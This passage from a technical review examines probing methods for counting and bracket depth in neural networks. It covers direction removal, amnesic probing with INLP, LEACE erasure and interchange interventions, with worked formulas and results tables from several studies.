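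For their next test, they removed that cue by using lists without numbers, and copied the state of a later item into the item before it. The model then skipped ahead and named the following record in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen3-8B and 21 of 30 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0 and 2 when they put back the item's own state. This looks like a counter that the model uses to find its place, but the copied state also contains the city's name, as they acknowledge, so the model could instead use the last city it listed to find the next one in the text, without counting.

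### What would prove that a model knows the count

The claim that a model knows the count but doesn't say it concerns the prompts that it answers wrongly, so the probe's accuracy on those prompts is what matters. Overall accuracies give a lower limit. If the probe is right on a share $a$ of the prompts and the model on a smaller share $m$, then among the prompts that the model gets wrong, the probe is right on at least

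$$\frac{a-m}{1-m}$$

For Garcia's passages, with $a = 0.987$ and $m = 0.137$, this is 98%. For Dai and Fan's mixed lists, the largest lead of 16 points guarantees only about 18%.

The probe also has to read the count rather than something correlated with it, such as prompt length. This requires prompts with the same length and different counts, which Garcia and Dai and Fan used and Venkatesh's probes did not. A stronger test would fit the probe only on prompts that the model answers correctly, then apply it to prompts of the same lengths and counts that the model gets wrong. A probe fitted on the failures may learn to compute a count from information that the model never combined. If a probe fitted on the successes also works on the failures, the model at least encodes the count in the same way in both cases.

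Even a perfect score on that test would show only that the count can be read from the model. Supporting the claim that the model knows the count would require an intervention that lets it answer correctly without teaching it to count. The intervention should work over a range of counts, since a model that answers 11 for both ten and eleven items is right once by luck. It also shouldn't supply the answer from outside, as swapping the last hidden state does. Replacing the late MLP in Llama-3.2-3B comes closest, with three right answers out of six, but the lists in that test still don't separate the count from the length. The claim remains unproven for all of these models. Garcia's passages provide the strongest evidence that an exact count is readable where the model fails, and would be a good place to try such an intervention.

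## Whether the network uses the count that the probe reads

A control task can't show whether a network uses the count, because the task doesn't involve the network's output. Suppose someone changes only the output layer of a trained transformer, so that the layer ignores every direction related to the count. The hidden states stay the same, and so do the probe's accuracy, the control's accuracy and the selectivity. But the altered network doesn't use the count, even if the original did. To tell the two networks apart, one has to edit the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

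### Removing a direction

The simplest edit removes the direction along which the probe reads the count. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, then $w\cdot h$ is the amount of it in the state $h$, and the edited state is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(w\cdot h)\,w$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component of $h$ along $w$ and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 5)$, then $w\cdot h = 7$ and the edited state is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Almost any edit can harm a network, so researchers also remove random directions and check whether removing $w$ does more damage.

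This kind of test became widely known through Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They wanted to know whether BERT uses grammatical information when it predicts words. Removing one probe's directions was not enough, because a new probe could often find the property again. They therefore trained a second probe on the edited states, removed its directions too, and continued until a new probe scored within one percentage point of the majority-class rate. This procedure has the name iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. In the version below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time before any removal. The accuracies are in per cent:

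| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe detected the ends of phrases with accuracy far above the majority-class rate of 58.5%, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property harmed performance.

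In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network as extra input and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered to 97% with the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% with dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had destroyed other information as well. This is unsurprising, since the removal took 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states.

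They considered using Hewitt and Liang's control task here but decided against it. A probe for that task relies on recognising words, so removing the directions it uses makes words harder to tell apart. That makes a network worse at predicting words, whether or not it uses parts of speech.

The random-direction control can also change the conclusion. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the experiments. INLP had to remove more directions than before, and removing random directions did more damage than removing the real ones in two of the three. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, the one that runs from the average state of that class to the average of the others. The loss for the 45 part-of-speech tags shrank from 80 percentage points to 29,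 while removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of less than one point. So BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but most of the original damage came from INLP itself.

### Removing depth from networks that count brackets

Singh applied the test to transformers trained on shuffle languages. A linear softmax probe has a row of weights for every possible depth, so it doesn't give a single direction to remove. Singh used the top right singular vector of the weight matrix $W$, which is the unit vector $w$ that makes $Ww$ longest and so the direction in which a change to the hidden state affects the probe's class scores most. Singh removed this direction from the hidden states at several strengths $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and fed the edited states to the output layer.

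In Shuffle-6, accuracy at single positions fell slightly, but the share of strings with no errors fell to nearly zero. Random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the stack representation is "causally necessary for model performance".

Whole-string accuracy makes the damage look larger than it is because, as Singh points out, errors compound across positions. If a network is right at 95% of positions and its errors are independent, it gets only 28% of 25-symbol strings entirely right. At 83% per position, the figure is about 1%. Whole-string accuracy could also collapse because the network loses a single yes-or-no answer. If the edit makes the network predict at every position that a closing round bracket is not allowed, every string that contains a round bracket has at least one error, even if the predictions for the other eleven symbols are perfect.

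The edited states passed only through the output layer, which is linear. It gives symbol $j$ the score $u_j\cdot h + b_j$ and allows the symbol if the score is positive. Removing $w$ changes this score by

$$-\alpha\,(w\cdot h)(w\cdot u_j)$$

The experiment therefore tests whether the probe's direction overlaps with the output weights $u_j$. It can't show whether the transformer used a count to compute the hidden state, and Singh leaves edits in the middle of the network to future work. Singh also takes the sharp collapse as evidence that no other encoding of depth compensates for the lost one. But the output layer couldn't switch to another encoding even if the hidden state contained one, because its weights are fixed.

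Random directions are a weak comparison. In 64 dimensions, the squared overlap between a random direction and a given output vector $u_j$ (scaled to length 1) averages 1/64, so removing a random direction usually leaves the scores almost unchanged. A stronger comparison would use the depth directions of the other bracket types. Removing the direction for round brackets should spoil the predictions for `)` but not those for `]`.

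The direction $w$ may also be partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of $W$ changes every class score by $v\cdot h$, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But the singular vectors change, and if $v$ is large enough, the top one points along $v$, which may be unrelated to depth. Plain gradient descent would leave this shared part at its random starting value, because the softmax gradients for the classes add up to zero. Adam, which Singh used, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the shared part can grow. Subtracting the average row from every row of $W$ before finding $w$ would remove the shared part.

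The hidden states need centring too, because the formula sets $w\cdot h$ to zero instead of to its average. Suppose $w\cdot h$ is 5 in every state and the output layer's bias is fitted to that value. The direction then doesn't distinguish any state from another, but setting $w\cdot h$ to zero shifts every score and may change every answer to "no". Tests with random directions would rarely reveal this problem, since the average state usually has only a small component along each one.

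Even with these repairs, the result would not show that the output layer uses the count, since its predictions only require knowing whether the depth is zero. Training sharpens the difference between zero and nonzero depths, so the probe's strongest direction may well separate those two cases. An experimenter could check by removing only the differences among the nonzero depths. If the predictions stayed the same, the output layer would be using whether the depth is zero and not the count.

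### Removing depth from networks that match brackets

Sharma and colleagues got the opposite result from two-layer transformers trained on properly nested strings. For four of these networks, whose training strings had 20 to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10 to 18, a ridge probe predicted depth with an R² of 0.71 to 0.89. Removing the probe's direction did not lower the networks' long-distance accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions for closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening bracket.

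They also probed for distance, meaning the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. This probe uses up to 32 directions, so they could remove subspaces of different sizes. The change in long-distance accuracy, where −1 would be a loss of 100 percentage points, was:

| Dimensions removed, out of 64 | Distance probe's subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
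| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Editing random subspaces did more harm than editing the probe's subspace at every size shown, so edits of these sizes can disrupt the network. In Singh's networks, by contrast, editing random directions did no harm.

Changing the attention had a much larger effect. At a closing bracket, the second layer normally puts about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues masked that connection, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they masked a random connection. Random connections usually carry very little attention, so this is a weak baseline, but a fall of 0.967 leaves almost no correct predictions. One network from a different random start did the matching in its first layer instead.

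Depth may still help the network find the matching bracket. After `([]`, the depth is 1, and the bracket to close next is the latest opening bracket that brought the depth to 1, which is `(`. A network that represents the depth at every position can therefore use it to locate this bracket. Once attention has retrieved the bracket's type, the depth is no longer needed, so removing it from the final state should not harm the prediction.

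Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to set its weights. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many dimensions they removed. They infer that attention probably uses the information that the probes decode, which qualifies their statement that depth and distance are "not causally necessary". The evidence is weaker for depth than for distance, because the removed subspaces had 8 to 32 dimensions and a ridge probe for depth supplies only one. They also report no control with random subspaces for this test, although removing random subspaces of the same sizes from the hidden states did great damage.

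Another of their results shows that a harmless removal may prove little. A linear probe read the type of the last open bracket from the final block's states with 100% accuracy. Removing the direction they took from this probe did far less damage than masking the attention, and they conclude that the network uses this information in the attention pattern, not the hidden state. But the final hidden state is the output layer's only input, so the bracket type must pass through it for the network to choose the right closing bracket. Removing one direction was therefore probably not enough to erase the type, since 20 bracket types can differ along as many as 19 directions.

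The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the tasks require different things. In Shuffle-k, the output layer needs a zero test for each bracket type, and a depth direction is likely to contain one. In a nested language with 20 bracket types, the output layer needs the type of the last open bracket, which depth doesn't supply. For example, `(` and `[` both have depth 1 but need different closing brackets. Depth does matter for ending the string, which is allowed only at depth zero. Long-distance accuracy wouldn't detect the loss of the ability to tell when the string may end, because it scores only closing brackets.

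### When removal takes too little or too much

*LEACE* (2023) shows that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every class. To keep linear probes from doing better than that on ten depths, all ten averages must be made equal, which can mean removing up to nine directions. Removing one direction is enough only if the averages lie on a straight line and the removal is along that line.

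A probe's direction can be the wrong one to remove, even for a single number. Suppose the first coordinate of the state is the count plus some noise, and the second is the same noise. A regression probe subtracts the second from the first and reads the count exactly, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Removing that direction leaves the sum of the two coordinates, which is the count plus twice the noise. If the counts 0 to 4 are equally common and the noise has a variance of 0.5, a new probe still reaches an R² of 0.5.

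The method in *LEACE*, least-squares concept erasure, uses the probe to measure the count but subtracts it along the direction in which the state changes with the count. Let $\mu$ be the average state, $w$ the weights of the best regression probe (without a penalty) and $c$ the covariance of the state with the count. For a single number, the method reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot c}\;c$$

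In the example, $c$ points along the first coordinate. The formula subtracts the count from that coordinate, apart from a constant that keeps the average unchanged, and leaves only noise in both coordinates. Of all linear edits (with a constant term) that prevent linear probes from reading the count, this one changes the states least on average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a single direction is equally good if the states have an average of zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. Real hidden states rarely meet these conditions.

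Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried least-squares erasure on BERT. For all three properties, it reduced word-prediction accuracy less than mean projection did, but still clearly more than removing random directions did.

Information can survive even when the average states for different depths are equal. If the states for depth 1 lie at 0 and those for depth 2 lie at −1 and +1 equally often, both averages are 0, but a probe with ReLU units can easily separate the two depths. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can still help rank examples when the averages are equal. Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later attention steps could recover a count by returning to the brackets at other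 positions. Editing the final state, as Singh did, prevents this but tests only the output layer.

Removing a probe's direction can also remove too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use correlated features even when the property's own features would give it perfect accuracy. The proof applies to probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If a correlated feature also separates those nearest examples, using it widens the margin, so the probe gives it some weight. Removing the probe's direction then damages that feature too.

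Amnesic probing has been tested on classifiers that didn't use the removed property at all. One classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", and the property removed was sentence length. Removing length should have made no difference, but repeated steps of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) eventually left the classifier no better than chance. This happened sooner when length and number words were more strongly correlated. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier relied on length. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because the first steps mixed the two features and made the classifier more sensitive to length than before.

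Depth probes have the same problem, since depth correlates with position and with the current symbol. Removing a direction that mixes these with depth could damage the output for reasons unrelated to counting, which would weaken a positive result like Singh's. A null result like that of Sharma and colleagues is weaker if the edit leaves some depth information in place. Retraining probes for depth, position and the current symbol on the edited states would show which problem occurred.

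Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose measuring both faults. They trained separate probes on unedited BERT states and applied them to edited ones. Completeness is how closely the probe's answer for the edited property matches the intended one. Selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, is how little the answers for other properties change. For the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, in BERT's last layer, they found:

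| Method | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE (removes the property) | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep (switches singular and plural) | 1.00 | 0.72 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes the state to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting the directions. Canby and colleagues suspect that removal fails because it produces a state that no sentence could produce. An English subject is either singular or plural, so a state with number removed has no natural counterpart. Their probes had not been trained on such states either, which may account for part of the low scores. Every prefix likewise has a depth, so the same problem applies to removing depth. If an edit instead changes the depth from 1 to 3, the rules of the language determine what the network should predict next.

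### Swapping one count for another

An interchange intervention copies part of a hidden state from one run of the network into another. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used this method to test whether networks keep a running count. Their networks read 1 to 20 items and a trigger symbol, then had to produce one response symbol for each item, followed by an end symbol. One natural program for this task adds 1 to a counter for each item, subtracts 1 for each response, and stops at zero.

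Suppose one run of the network, the target, has processed one item, then the trigger, then one response. Its count is 0, so it should stop. Another run, the source, has just processed three items, so its count is 3. If the researcher copies only the count from the source into the target, the target should produce three more responses and then stop. Grant and colleagues score a trial as correct only if the whole continuation matches the expected one.

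The difficulty is knowing which part of the state holds the count. They looked for it with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation $Q$ of the hidden state such that swapping a fixed set of the rotated coordinates has the intended effect:

$$h' = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ has ones for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere. Unlike a probe, $Q$ is fitted to the network's behaviour. The researchers used 10,000 pairs of runs to fit it and tested it on new pairs.

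When the items looked different from the responses, the swap produced the right continuation 94.6% of the time in GRUs and 99.3% in LSTMs. This is much stronger evidence of use than a removal provides, because the network produced a specific new number of responses after the edit instead of merely failing. Position can't explain the result, since the count falls during the responses while the position keeps rising. However, accuracy declined for larger counts and larger differences between the two runs, so Grant and colleagues call the variable graded instead of fully discrete.

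Correlation with the count is not enough to identify the units a network uses to count. In one LSTM with 20 hidden units, two units followed the count closely, but swapping both produced the right continuation in only 39.9% of trials.

In two-layer transformers trained on the same task, swapping the count worked in only 11% to 13% of trials. Most of these successes could be coincidence, because two randomly chosen runs have the same count about 8% of the time. The researchers then replaced the entire first-layer state at the latest position with one from another run. In 96.4% of trials, the transformer continued as it would have without the replacement.

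Each attention layer reads only the layer below, so passing a count from one position to the next takes a new layer for every step. Two layers can't carry a counter through 20 items, and these transformers recompute the answer from the individual symbols each time. When Grant and colleagues added or removed one symbol's contribution inside the attention step of a one-layer transformer without position vectors, they shifted its stopping point with 100% accuracy. A probe might read a running count from the states of such a network, since attention gathers the information needed to compute it, but later positions would not be using that count.

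A successful swap doesn't always identify the network's algorithm. When the items and responses were the same symbol, swapping the count in GRUs using a rotation reached only 37% accuracy. Allowing any invertible linear map raised this to 99%. But the same kind of map also reached 97% and 98% for the two variables of a different program, which counts items and responses separately and stops when the totals match. One program's count is the difference between the other's two totals, so a linear map can convert between them. A third program, which moves along a fixed interval in steps whose size depends on the number of items, fit less well, at 89% on this version of the task and 72% on the version with different symbols.
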